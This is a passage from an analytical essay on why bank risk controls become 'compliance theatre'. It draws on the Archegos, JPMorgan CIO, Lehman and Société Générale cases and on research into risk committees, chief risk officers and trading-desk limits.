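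Another reassurance was the bank's right to end the swaps or demand more margin. Staff cited it when they cut the margin in 2019, adopted the milder scenario, requested the temporary limit and raised the limit for potential exposure. But the business regarded demanding more margin as a "nuclear" option that could end the relationship. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the bank had raised margins only with the client's agreement, so in practice the right offered no protection if the client refused.

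Plans to fix a problem also helped justify exceptions. When the credit risk department asked in November to extend the temporary limit, it mentioned the coming move to dynamic margins, and in its January review it called the change a "major focus area". The software had been ready since September 2020, but the business did not put Archegos on the list of clients to move until 12 February 2021. The bank had moved only four clients by the time of the default, and it moved 195 in the 90 days afterwards.

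The gradual approach sometimes seemed to be working. Between late September and early December 2020, Archegos's exposure in the milder scenario fell from 209% of the limit to 166%, and by the end of the year its potential exposure was down to $31 million, so there was some case for waiting a few more weeks. Then the shares Archegos held rose sharply, and the fixed margins shrank again relative to its positions. Because the plan had no deadline, the bank never had to conclude that it had failed. By early March 2021, the bank's records had listed Archegos's potential exposure as a breach for 169 days. In its response to the investigation, Credit Suisse (2021) said that significant breaches lasting five business days would now go to its Executive Board and then to the board's risk committee.

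Doubts about that measure provided another excuse. The bank had changed the calculation in January 2020, and bad data had inflated some figures, so staff spent a long time checking high readings or discounted them. They were right to distrust the model, but they worried mainly that it overstated exposure. On 5 March 2021, three weeks before the default that cost the bank $5.5 billion, the model put its potential exposure to Archegos at about $220,000. Staff also had stress tests, which they trusted more and which had shown a serious breach since July 2020.

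Losing the client was easier to imagine than a default. In October 2020 the credit risk department warned that a sudden increase in margin could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster* described a business more afraid of losing a client than of the risks the client brought.

Archegos brought in about $16 million in revenue in 2020, and the business expected $40 million in 2021. Even at that higher rate, covering the $1.46 billion stress loss in the committee's March papers would have taken 36 years of revenue, before any costs. The page on Archegos that members saw at their first meeting had already shown that the year's revenue so far was 1% of the stress exposure.

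## Why risk staff go along

A credit risk analyst at Credit Suisse complained that the business's risk team had lost its backbone. A month later, his own department asked for a higher limit for Archegos, even though it knew how large the exposure was.

Researchers have offered several explanations for this behaviour, mostly from studying schools, workplaces, law courts and the space programme. More than one may apply to the same bank, but the remedies differ. Giving risk staff more power would help if they are afraid to refuse a request, but it would do little if they no longer notice that anything is wrong.

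### Controls adopted to look respectable

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many of a firm's departments and procedures exist because investors, courts and the public expect a proper organisation to have them, rather than because they help the firm do its work. One of their examples is a firm's economists. Even if nobody reads or believes the economists' analyses, these reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can cite them to show that the decision was rational. A bank's stress tests could serve the same two purposes.

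Rules adopted for this reason often get in the way of the work. Organisations cope by letting the work depart from the rules, which is the decoupling described earlier. A thorough inspection would expose the gap, so people inspect lightly and assume that their colleagues are competent and honest. Checking someone's work closely suggests distrust, and staff learn to avoid it. This fits the Société Générale accountant's description of her own persistence as "an excess of zealousness". Meyer and Rowan thought such trust was not fraudulent and might even be the best way to get people to work hard under rules that don't suit the job.

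They expected decoupling mainly where output is hard to judge. A trading desk produces a profit figure every day, but a risk department's main output is the losses it prevents. By this reasoning, a bank could manage its traders closely and still have a largely ceremonial risk department.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, people don't follow the rule, as when Lehman stopped enforcing its limit on single deals. In means–ends decoupling, they follow the rule but it does little for its purpose, as with most of the alerts about Kerviel. The paper argues that means–ends decoupling is now more common, because outsiders press organisations to show that they do what their policies require. It also argues that this kind of decoupling makes organisations more complicated, keeps them in permanent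 reform and diverts resources from their main goals. A supervisor who checks only whether staff follow procedures could therefore get rid of the first kind of theatre and encourage the second.

But outside pressure affects organisations differently. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities around San Francisco about strategic planning, a practice borrowed from business. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first. Some did so because a funder required it, others because a board member suggested it or the director had heard about it on a course. Some became fervent believers in planning, while others never put their plans into practice. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, conducted 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical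 pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Some did it deliberately, while in others it resulted from uncoordinated local decisions.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office dealt with breaches of its credit-spread limits internally, and the breaches didn't stop the trades. This counts against the view that appearances are the main cause of theatre, because theatre should then be rare in controls that no outsider sees.

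### Legal credit for having a programme

A compliance programme can also save a firm money in court. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) describes how American law reduces or removes a firm's liability if the firm can show that it had an "effective" programme. Judges can easily see a code of conduct, a training course or a complaints procedure, but they have trouble telling afterwards whether any of these changed what people did. A firm that profits from misconduct can therefore copy the visible parts and continue the misconduct. Law-abiding firms have to buy them too, because courts treat firms without them harshly. Since both kinds of firm then have programmes, having one is little evidence that a firm obeys the law.

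Krawiec found only three large studies of whether the compliance programmes recommended in US sentencing guidelines deter illegal conduct, and none showed that they did. In one study, of workplace safety, firms with more of the recommended elements had more wilful and repeated violations, the kinds that managers are most likely to know about. The researchers suspected that firms were using the programmes to hide managers' involvement or limit liability. But a firm that inspectors keep catching has more reason to set up a programme, so the study is better evidence that the programmes don't help than that they do harm.

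The sociologist Lauren Edelman added that firms help to decide what counts as compliance. When a law is vague, firms create policies and offices to show that they are obeying it. As these become common, judges start to treat their existence as proof of compliance. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, tested the consequences using 989 federal opinions on employment discrimination. An employee's odds of winning even partly were about two-thirds lower for each policy or procedure that a judge accepted as evidence of fairness without examining it. That reduction was almost as large as the 70% for each one that a judge examined and found adequate.

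A judge who has already decided for the employer might mention the policy only to justify the decision. Krieger and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but the pattern remained when they compared opinions by the same judge. It was also strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favour employees.

The Securities and Exchange Commission treated Lehman similarly when it asked only whether staff had properly escalated a 20% breach. But the legal account fits discrimination better than trading losses. An employer that discriminates harms someone else, while a bank with useless limits may lose its own money, so it has a strong reason to want limits that work. The account therefore needs the further assumption, which Krawiec also discussed, that managers may collect the gains from misconduct and bear few of the losses. The account is also better at explaining why a bank sets up a risk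 department than why someone in it approves a breach.

### Records that protect the people who keep them

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, offers an explanation that also applies to individuals. *The risk management of everything* distinguishes primary risks, such as a client's default, from secondary risks, such as taking the blame for it. It argues that professions and agencies that are supposed to handle primary risks for other people are "focusing increasingly on their own risks". *Organized Uncertainty* (2007) describes a need, driven by fear of sanction, to show "that they have done everything that is reasonable".

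A risk officer who logs a breach, emails a warning and has the discussion minuted reduces the secondary risk, but the primary risk is unchanged unless someone acts on the warning. Staff can also cite one record to support another. When Credit Suisse's credit risk department asked for the higher Archegos limit, it cited the oversight committee's recent discussion of the client.

If this account is right, harsher punishment after a loss will produce more documents but not necessarily less risk, and people will be careful about what they write. JPMorgan's staff fit the second prediction poorly. They wrote "We need to win on the methodology" and looked forward to the day when "limit issues" would cease, which nobody trying to build a defence would put in writing. They seem to have been thinking about the immediate limit rather than a future investigator.

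Records kept for protection can still be useful. Accountants at Société Générale questioned Kerviel's trades again because they were using a file that predated his cancellations. Power's later work also allows for such cases, since he wrote in *Artefacts of risk management* (2016) that people who do risk work sometimes resist the demand for auditable records and sometimes give in to it.

### Exceptions that become normal

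The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a seal in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan showed that they had analysed the damage each time, found reasons to consider it acceptable and recorded their decision as the rules required. They came to expect damage that had once surprised them, a process Vaughan called "normalisation of deviance". She had first suspected that managers broke safety rules to keep to the launch schedule, but concluded that they had largely followed the rules.

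In a bank, tolerance for breaches would start to grow when someone accepts one for a good reason and nothing bad happens. Staff then compare the next reading with the last one they accepted instead of the limit. If they tolerate readings up to 20% above the last one, ten exceptions can take a client from a $20 million limit to a $124 million exposure, even though no single step looks alarming.

The quiet period between exceptions is weak evidence that the position is safe, though it feels stronger. A client with a 2% chance of defaulting each year has about a 90% chance of getting through five years without a default.

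This could easily have happened at Credit Suisse, with its backlog of unresolved breaches. Société Générale fits less well, because the differences between its books and those of ClickOptions jumped within a month instead of growing gradually. Staff there seem to have got used to the explanation, which they had accepted for small differences and then for much larger ones.

Normalisation is worst at explaining people who stayed alarmed. Credit Suisse's analyst did not think the Archegos breaches were normal, and Lehman's chief risk officer "hit the roof" over Archstone. Their banks took the risks anyway, so we also need to explain why their objections carried so little weight.

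### Who pays for a refusal

An economist would start with each person's incentives. Suppose a client earns a bank $20 million a year and has a 2% annual chance of a default that would cost the bank $1.5 billion. The expected loss is $30 million a year, so the bank should demand more margin or drop the client.

If the risk officer insists on this and the client leaves, the bank loses $20 million of revenue, and everyone knows whose decision it was. In 49 years out of 50 there is no default, and the refusal looks needless. If the client defaults at another bank, the $1.5 billion the officer saved never appears in the accounts. An officer who approves the client pleases the business in most years and, after a default, shares the blame with everyone else who signed. Approving can therefore be sensible for the officer even when it is bad for the bank.

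The imbalance is worse if the business also influences the officer's career. At Lehman, management removed the head of fixed income partly for not growing the business fast enough, which showed everyone below what management valued. Speeches about responsibility are unlikely to outweigh such signals. Langevoort (2016) draws on organisational behaviour and financial economics to explain why compliance cultures resist exhortation and appeals to "tone at the top".

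Incentives explain the Archegos decisions well, since the business feared losing the client and said so. They explain less about Société Générale, where the accountants who compared the bank's books with those of ClickOptions had no obvious stake in keeping Kerviel trading but still accepted the explanations they received.

### How some risk managers gain influence

Field studies suggest that a risk manager's position on the organisation chart does not determine their influence. Anette Mikes, Matthew Hall and Yuval Millo followed the risk groups of two British banks, which they called Saxon and Anglo, for more than five years. In *How Experts Gain Influence* (2013), they reported that the two groups had similar formal standing, but Saxon's took part in important work throughout the bank while Anglo's was barely visible outside its own specialism.

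The researchers attributed the difference largely to what the risk managers did. The influential ones looked for new problems where their expertise could help, built tools others wanted to use, learned from colleagues in the business and explained their results in person. A group that only sends out reports can carry out its formal duties without affecting any decision.

In an earlier study, *From counting risk to making risk count* (2011), Mikes drew on two detailed cases and interviews at five other large banks. Some risk departments concentrated on measurement. Others distrusted the numbers and gave top managers scenarios and opinions about emerging dangers. Risk staff sometimes tried to extend their responsibilities and sometimes to limit them. So a narrow, form-filling role can suit risk staff, who then have less to answer for, and the business doesn't always impose it.

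Saxon and Anglo operated in the same country and industry, so outside pressure alone is unlikely to explain why their risk groups fared so differently. But the researchers were studying influence, and an influential risk manager doesn't necessarily reduce risk. Risk managers can become popular with a business by helping it get what it wants. At Credit Suisse, the head of the business's risk team, who came from sales, had no trouble being heard and used that influence to argue for easier terms for Archegos.

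### What would tell the explanations apart

All five accounts can describe a committee that approves a bad exception. They differ over what should make such approvals more or less common.

| Explanation | Theatre should grow when | Theatre should shrink when |
|---|---|---|
| Looking respectable | Outsiders judge a bank by its visible controls | Outsiders can see how much risk it takes |
| Legal credit | A programme reduces penalties whether or not it works | Courts and supervisors demand evidence that it works |
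| Protective records | Investigators are looking for someone to blame | Staff can use their judgement without fear of punishment |
| Normalised exceptions | Many exceptions pass without a loss | Newcomers compare readings with the original limit |
| Incentives | The business controls risk staff's careers | Risk staff can block trades and affect traders' pay |

The clearest contrast is between explanations based on appearances and those based on incentives. If banks adopt controls to satisfy outsiders, closer outside scrutiny should produce more compliance theatre. But if risk staff go along because refusing would hurt them, scrutiny should matter less than whether risk staff have power over positions and pay.

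The effect of scrutiny depends on what outsiders examine. Research cited by Krieger and colleagues found that American employers promoted more women and minorities into management when they had to answer for specific goals and timetables, while diversity training and diversity evaluations did little. Similarly, a supervisor who asks which positions a bank cut last quarter could get the bank to take smaller positions, whereas asking for the risk committee's minutes may just improve the minutes.

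Whether risk staff go along also depends on who deals with the regulator. In an ethnography of safety practices at several sites, Silbey and a co-author found that staff saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how continuous their contact with it was. A risk officer who sees the supervisor as an ally might use the supervisor's questions to win an argument with the business.

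The bank cases can't separate the effects of scrutiny from those of incentives, because the two usually change together. Credit Suisse moved clients to dynamic margins much faster after Archegos defaulted. By then regulators were watching, but the bank had also just taken a huge loss, and nobody had to justify a refusal any more. A better test would be to follow banks where only one of the two changed, for instance because a new rule required them to appoint a senior risk officer without giving that person a veto.

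Critics can fairly object that the sociological accounts explain any outcome after the fact. If staff ignore a rule, that counts as policy–practice decoupling. If they follow it and nothing improves, that counts as means–ends decoupling. If the rule works, the explanation is that the organisation was under stronger pressure to perform. Normalisation has a similar weakness, because researchers usually look for accepted anomalies after a disaster, although engineers and bankers accept many others that never cause one. Incentive explanations are also vulnerable, since we can imagine a motive for almost anything.

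The best reply is to make predictions that could fail. Meyer and Rowan suggested several tests, including an experiment on whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include economic projections, and whether the difference is larger in societies where such projections are common. Edelman's theory has faced a harder test, because it implies that judges should rely more on company policies as those policies spread, and most of all when judges can't observe the conduct in question. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues examined 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 in *When organizations rule* (2011) and found both patterns. Judges deferred to policies more in cases about an employer's hidden motives than in harassment cases, even though the Supreme Court had expressly made policies relevant to harassment.

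That result supports the theory as an account of how judges behave. But judges see a firm's policies from outside and only after something has gone wrong, while risk staff see the bank's positions every day. The closest equivalent for banks is a statistical study of how their use of derivatives changed after they appointed chief risk officers.

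## Do risk functions reduce risk-taking?

The investigations of Société Générale, JPMorgan, Lehman Brothers and Credit Suisse show how controls fail but not how often, because all four followed huge losses.

An inquiry into a large trading loss may not show how often risk limits work. Suppose traders breach their limits 1,000 times. Managers order the trader to cut the position in 950 cases and grant an exception in the other 50, one of which ends in a huge loss. Investigators will find a breach that managers waived. If managers had instead granted 950 exceptions and ordered 50 cuts, the inquiry report could be almost identical, although the limits would have worked 5% of the time rather than 95%. Even the auditors' count of open breaches at Credit Suisse leaves out those that staff had already closed.

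To measure what risk functions achieve, researchers have to include the banks where nothing went wrong. They also need a way to tell what a bank would have done without its risk staff.

### Banks with stronger risk functions

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk functions of the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in the United States. Their index measured how much standing risk staff had and how well information reached the board. It included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included the banking experience of the directors who oversaw risk and how often they met.

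For 2000 to 2008, the researchers compared the index with several measures of risk based on share and option prices. One was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's shares on the stock market's worst 5% of days each year. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average), its tail risk the next year was 0.62 standard deviations lower. If bank shares fell by an average of 5% on those days, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the bank's shares would fall by about 3.8% instead.

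Banks with a high index in 2006 also held fewer risky mortgage securities and had a smaller share of bad loans during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. In a later version of the paper, with data from 1995 to 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) again found that banks with a higher index had lower tail risk. These banks also had higher returns on assets.

One objection is that cautious banks may both take less risk and build strong risk functions, which could produce a large difference even if the functions did nothing. For example, half of all banks might be cautious and lose 2% on bad days, while the other half are aggressive and lose 4%. If 80% of the cautious banks and 20% of the aggressive ones have strong risk functions, banks with strong functions will lose 2.4% on average and the rest 3.6%. Losses in the first group are a third lower only because more of its banks are cautious.

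Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in caution between banks. They also used each bank's history from at least three years earlier to allow for the effect of past risk on the current risk function. The association held in both tests, but neither fully rules out the effect of a change in a bank's attitude. For example, a new chief executive who arrives after a bad year may promote the risk officer and sell risky assets in the same month.

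Reverse causation can also make risk functions look less effective than they are, because a bank moving into riskier business has more reason to hire strong risk staff. The study is good evidence that banks with powerful risk functions have lower risk, but weaker evidence that the risk functions cause it.

### Chief risk officers and new derivatives

By contrast, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that among the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010, those with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskier kinds of derivatives, such as credit derivatives, swaps and privately negotiated options. They were not more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and better understood. The University of Toronto, where Pernell works, gives the example of JPMorgan, whose credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between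 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008.

One explanation is that the officers came to seek the highest return for the risk taken, rather than the fewest disasters. Risk managers had gained influence during the financial turmoil of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s. They then presented themselves as people who could raise profits.

That goal makes a risk officer depend heavily on how the bank measures risk. If a new product is expected to earn $10 million on a measured risk of $50 million, it appears to return 20%. If its true risk is $200 million, it returns 5%. An officer who ranks products by this ratio will therefore tend to favour those whose risk the bank has underestimated. The bank is most likely to misjudge the risk of new products.

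The other explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to be careless afterwards. Dobbin and his co-authors extended the idea to organisations. They suggested that trading desk managers policed their own risks less once their bank had appointed someone to look after risk. Staff at Société Générale were similarly reluctant to repeat a check that another team had already made.

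The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the officers' goals were the problem, a bank could avoid it by appointing someone whose main aim was to prevent disasters. Licensing could still occur under such an officer, and it would do most harm if the officer had a grand title but little power, because the desks would become less careful and nobody else would check their risks. Canada is a partial test, because many of its banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives. This suggests that appointing a chief risk officer doesn't by itself make a bank reckless, though Pernell could not say whether the officers' goals or closer supervision by chief executives and investors made the difference.

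Reverse causation is a problem here too. A bank that planned to expand in credit derivatives had good reason to appoint a chief risk officer first. Futures and forwards didn't increase, so these banks weren't just trading more of everything, but a planned move into new products would explain that pattern equally well. Holdings of derivatives are also a rough measure of risk. A bank that sells protection to one client and buys the same protection from another has twice the contracts but very little exposure to the market.

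### When the law required them

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American banking law passed after the crisis, let researchers study banks that had not chosen their risk functions. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a risk committee of the board, and those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used these thresholds as a natural experiment, with data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015.

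They first identified 52 banks that were above the $10 billion threshold both when the law passed and when it took effect. Of these, 38 already had a committee and 14 had to create one. The researchers calculated how much risk changed in each group, measuring it mainly by the daily volatility of the banks' shares. They then subtracted one change from the other, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the end of the crisis. Volatility fell in both groups, and the difference between the two declines was small and statistically insignificant.

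They also compared banks on either side of the threshold, since a bank with $9 billion in assets should be much like one with $11 billion, except that the law applies only to the larger one. Among banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets, they found no significant effect of being required to set up a committee.

Surprisingly, daily volatility at banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer ended up 0.4 percentage points higher than the comparison implied, a large difference when the median was 1.7%. But there were only four such banks. The comparison banks had also become much more volatile during the crisis, so their volatility had more room to fall afterwards, which would make the four look worse. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer significant.

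With groups this small, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit of either requirement. They later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis, using five measures of risk. Their *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that the requirements significantly reduced risk in 3% of these versions, significantly increased it in 14% and made no significant difference in 83%. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce a significant result in each direction in about 2.5% of versions. The versions overlap, so the 14% is not strong evidence that the requirements increased risk, but there is no sign of the reduction Congress wanted.

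This doesn't prove that the new committees were compliance theatre. Some banks may have taken less risk while others took more because they trusted their controls, and the two effects would cancel out in the average. Some boards may also have already been overseeing risk adequately through their audit committees, in which case the law mostly moved that work to a different committee.

The researchers could check from public filings whether a committee existed, had an independent chair and met every quarter, but not whether its members understood risk management, which the law also required. Mentions of the word "risk" were easier to count, and rose from an average of 170 in banks' annual filings in 2005 to 322 in 2015.

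### Presence, power and choice

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers were comparing different things.

| Study | What differed between banks | Who chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | How strong the risk function was | The bank | Less risk where it was stronger |
| Pernell and colleagues | Whether there was a chief risk officer | The bank, under pressure from regulators | More of the riskier derivatives |
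| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Whether there was a committee or chief risk officer | The law | No detectable reduction in risk |

Ellul and Yerramilli defined the roles broadly, counting a chief credit officer as a chief risk officer, for example. Balasubramanyan and colleagues pointed out that, by this definition, every bank in the sample had a risk committee throughout and a chief risk officer by 2008. Having a committee therefore can't explain why some of these banks were safer than others. The index largely measured differences in pay, experience and the frequency of meetings, which come closer to measuring power. Research that Ellul and Yerramilli cited supports this reading. It found that mortgages had lower default rates when the lender's risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay.

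A legal requirement to create a risk committee does not easily make a bank follow the committee's advice. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, used data from 2003 to 2018 to compare banks that set up committees before Dodd-Frank with those that did so because of it. Risk did not fall at the banks that had to comply. Shares in the banks that had set up committees voluntarily fell less on their worst days, although these banks' overall volatility was higher.

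The banks that volunteered did best when their committees included people with experience in risk or finance. An increase in the share of such members from zero to half was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25% of assets, when the average was about 0.5%. Banks with such members also earned more for their shareholders relative to the volatility of their shares.

However, voluntary risk committees do not always help. Of the 61 large banks in the sample in 2006, 24 already had one, and they came through the financial crisis no better than the others. An earlier study of committees that financial firms formed voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 concluded that their effect was largely symbolic. Differences between banks that volunteered and the rest may also reflect existing caution, since a board that recruits experts for its risk committee probably cares about risk already.

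Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the risk committee chairs of 14 banks and concluded that these committees did not simply approve whatever management proposed. The chairs spoke directly to the chief risk officer and often to regulators. But they were describing their own work, and they reported few disagreements with management over risk policy. Across the wider group of 19 financial firms interviewed, regulatory matters took up about half of meeting time, which left less time to look for dangers that regulators had not asked about.

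The strongest causal evidence thus concerns only whether banks have a committee, and it shows no benefit from having one. The evidence that risk officers' power matters is more encouraging but weaker, because no comparable law has forced some banks to give their risk officers a veto while exempting similar ones.

### Trading desks near their limits

Data on individual trading desks are more direct, since they show what traders do as they approach a limit. Large American banks must report their desks' limits, risk readings and positions to regulators every day. In *Risk-averse Dealers in a Risk-free Market*, Li, Petrasek and Tian (2025) used these confidential reports to study 18 desks trading US government bonds (Treasuries) at 10 large banks from 2015 to March 2023.

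The desks' VaR limits rarely changed. A limit had a 99.5% chance of staying the same on any given day, so each desk's limit changed little more than once a year on average. On average, desks used about 30% of their limit. When a desk's usage doubled, its net position tended to be 3.1% smaller the next day than it would otherwise have been, and 7% smaller after two weeks.

Some of this reduction would happen without any limit. These desks buy bonds from clients to resell, so a desk with an unusually large holding today will probably have a smaller one next week. A desk may also sell because it expects prices to fall. To isolate the limit's effect, Li and colleagues used changes in the limits on the bank's other desks, which reflect its general willingness to take risk rather than conditions in the Treasury market. Using only the variation in limit usage that these changes could explain, they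 estimated that a doubling of usage reduced the net position by 25.6% over a week, compared with 5.8% in the simpler calculation. The larger figure may be too high if senior managers who wanted less risk also told the Treasury desk directly to sell.

The limits mattered most in March 2020, when investors rushed to sell Treasuries as the pandemic began. Volatility pushed up the desks' VaR, and average usage of the limits approached 100%. On 13 March, usage ranged from 15% at one desk to 108% at another. Banks did raise some limits, but too late and by too little to offset the increase in risk. Desks closer to their limits bought less from clients. They also sold more bonds to the Federal Reserve, which was buying them to calm the market, and accepted slightly lower prices. Traders would have had little reason to sell at a worse price if they could count on an exception, so these limits were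 not theatre.

The limits also made the desks pull back when buyers were most needed, even though the desks were supposed to buy when clients needed to sell. A bank that never relaxed a limit would make such episodes worse, which is one reason to allow exceptions.

Desks in other markets behaved similarly. *Internal Risk Limits of Dealers and Corporate Bond Market Making* used the same kind of data for corporate bonds from 2017 to 2020. It found that desks with tighter limits later added less to their holdings, and that in March 2020 banks again eased limits by less than risk had risen. In *Dealer Risk Limits and Currency Returns*, Barbiero, Bräuning and colleagues found that when currency desks' limits changed, the desks changed their positions and charged clients a wider margin between buying and selling prices. Lloyd's *Discussion* (2024) of that paper gives the sample as 167 desks at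 11 banking groups.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that bank risk limits are generally for show. But they are averages, so there could still be a few desks whose managers waive every breach, and they come from desks that mostly trade assets they can sell quickly. A Treasury desk can get back under its limit within a day by selling some bonds. Lehman could not sell its stake in Archstone that quickly, and at Credit Suisse, reducing an exposure often meant confronting a client.

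## What makes a limit bind

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, defended soft limits by arguing that a breach should prompt discussion rather than force a sale. Risk models are sometimes wrong, and JPMorgan's old VaR model was probably too cautious. A desk that must sell whenever a reading jumps will make many unnecessary sales, often at poor prices.

Whether a committee should discuss a breach before the desk has to sell depends on how much a wrong decision would cost. Suppose a desk breaches its limit 20 times a year and loses $500,000 each time it has to sell. Nineteen of the breaches are false alarms, and one is the start of a serious loss. Under a hard limit, the desk sells all 20 times. Under a soft limit, a committee that recognises 16 of the false alarms saves $8 million a year, but it may also let the desk keep the dangerous position. If that mistake would cost $40 million,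 the committee saves money on average as long as it makes the mistake in fewer than one year in five. If the mistake would cost $400 million, the threshold is one year in 50. A soft limit therefore suits a desk whose worst loss is modest much better than it suits a client or portfolio that could cost the bank billions.

Dimon's argument also assumes that the conversation takes place and that it can end in "no". JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) dealt with breaches of its credit-spread limits internally, so nobody with a different interest took part. Credit Suisse's staff discussed Archegos for months, but the business would not raise Archegos's margin without the client's consent, which in effect let the client decide.

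### Comparing similar banks and desks

JPMorgan's investment bank traded credit products similar to the CIO's, under the same chief executive. It enforced limits on losses and on concentrated positions, while the CIO ignored some of its limits and lacked others. The attitude of top management therefore can't fully explain the CIO's failures. A more likely reason is that JPMorgan expected its investment bank to take large trading risks and had built controls for them, whereas the CIO's official job was to invest spare deposits. But this is a single comparison, and the investment bank may not have faced the same pressure to shrink a portfolio without taking losses.

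Bank supervisors from five countries made a broader comparison in late 2007, when they interviewed senior managers at 11 large banks and securities firms. Some had just lost heavily on American subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit records. Most of the losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool mortgage bonds and divide the payments into slices. These firms had kept the "super-senior" slices, the last to take losses, and treated them as almost safe.

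Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) reports that some of the firms had seen the danger by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge while doing so was still fairly cheap. Their senior managers made a plan for the whole firm instead of leaving the decision to each business. At some firms with larger losses, limits on the size of the balance sheet "may have been freely exceeded rather than serving as a constraint". In leveraged lending, all the lenders could see that the terms protecting them were getting weaker, but some ignored their limits on these loans while others made fewer of them.

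The more successful firms also used several risk measures with different assumptions, sometimes including the gross size of positions. This makes it harder to end a breach by changing a model, because the position still looks large on another measure.

None of the firms had a problem with the formal independence of its risk staff, so independence did not distinguish the firms that avoided large losses from those that didn't. At the firms that avoided them, risk staff also had authority and dealt directly with senior business managers.

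Hindsight weakens these findings. The Senior Supervisors Group already knew which firms had lost money, and managers whose firms had done well would naturally remember good discussions. Some firms may also have avoided CDOs by luck. The supervisors looked only at results up to the end of 2007, and a firm that had avoided the first losses could still fail in 2008.

When Archegos defaulted, the banks that served as its brokers lost roughly $10 billion in total, of which Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion. Some of the others held more margin or sold their shares faster. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) concluded that by late February 2021 it should have been obvious to Credit Suisse that its terms were more generous than those of other brokers. In December 2020 the bank had also given up a way of learning about Archegos's other holdings, by agreeing to raise the threshold above which Archegos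 had to disclose its stake in a company from 5% to 20%.

Margin gives a bank time to sell a client's shares. If the shares fall by five percentage points a day, a margin of 7.5% covers a day and a half of losses, and 20% covers four days. Selling quickly can protect one bank but not all of them, because each sale lowers the price for those still holding the same shares. Higher margins can protect every bank, provided the banks collect them before the client gets into trouble.

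### Features that might make a limit bind

These comparisons suggest features that banks could build into their limits. Most of these features existed in at least one of the failed cases, and those cases show where they fell short.

**Automatic consequences.** If a breach triggers a response automatically, no risk officer has to choose to upset a colleague or client. Dynamic margining does this by raising the margin as the position grows. Instructions that depend on people are easier to miss. On 12 March 2021, Credit Suisse accidentally let Archegos renew more than $13 billion of swaps, most at a 7.5% margin, although the business's risk team had clearly told traders not to. A block in the trading system would have prevented this. The mistake did little damage only because the old swaps would not have expired until the end of March, after Archegos had defaulted.

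Forcing a sale automatically is riskier, as the Treasury market showed in March 2020, and it would have been useless for Lehman's stake in Archstone, which nobody wanted to buy. But a bank can automatically stop a desk from adding to a position even when the desk can't sell. A freeze at the time of the January 2012 breach would have prevented much of the later growth in the CIO's portfolio. The hard part is deciding which trades to exempt. A desk needs to hedge, and the CIO's traders described many of their new trades as reducing risk. A freeze based on gross size would have stopped those trades, but it would also stop some genuine hedges.

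Credit Suisse's temporary $900 million limit for Archegos had an expiry date, but the date made no difference. A senior risk officer approved the limit on the day he received the request and extended it the morning after staff asked for an extension, although the exposure had not fallen. An expiry date is more likely to work if each renewal needs approval from one level higher. A bank could also refuse any renewal unless the exposure has fallen since the last one.

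**A limit is more likely to bind if the person who approves it gains nothing from the trade**, but that person also needs a separate source of information and the authority to refuse. The officer who approved the Archegos limit worked in risk, not in the business, but he relied on what other staff chose to tell him. The people with most reason to object may not have known about the client. US staff negotiated and monitored the swaps, but the bank booked them in the UK. By March 2021 the UK subsidiary held $23 billion of Archegos's positions, compared with $600 million at the US entity, and some senior people in the UK had not heard of the client until 24 March.

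**Independent pricing.** Some of the more successful firms in 2007 checked their valuations by selling a small part of a holding. Suppose a desk values bonds with a face value of $1 billion at 98 cents on the dollar. It sells $10 million of them and gets 90 cents. The remaining $990 million is worth about $79 million less than the desk had reported, and the desk would probably get even less if it had to sell everything at once. At JPMorgan's CIO, test sales might have shown managers how far the traders' prices had moved towards the favourable end of the range. Independent pricing would have helped much less with Archegos, where the shares had public market prices throughout.

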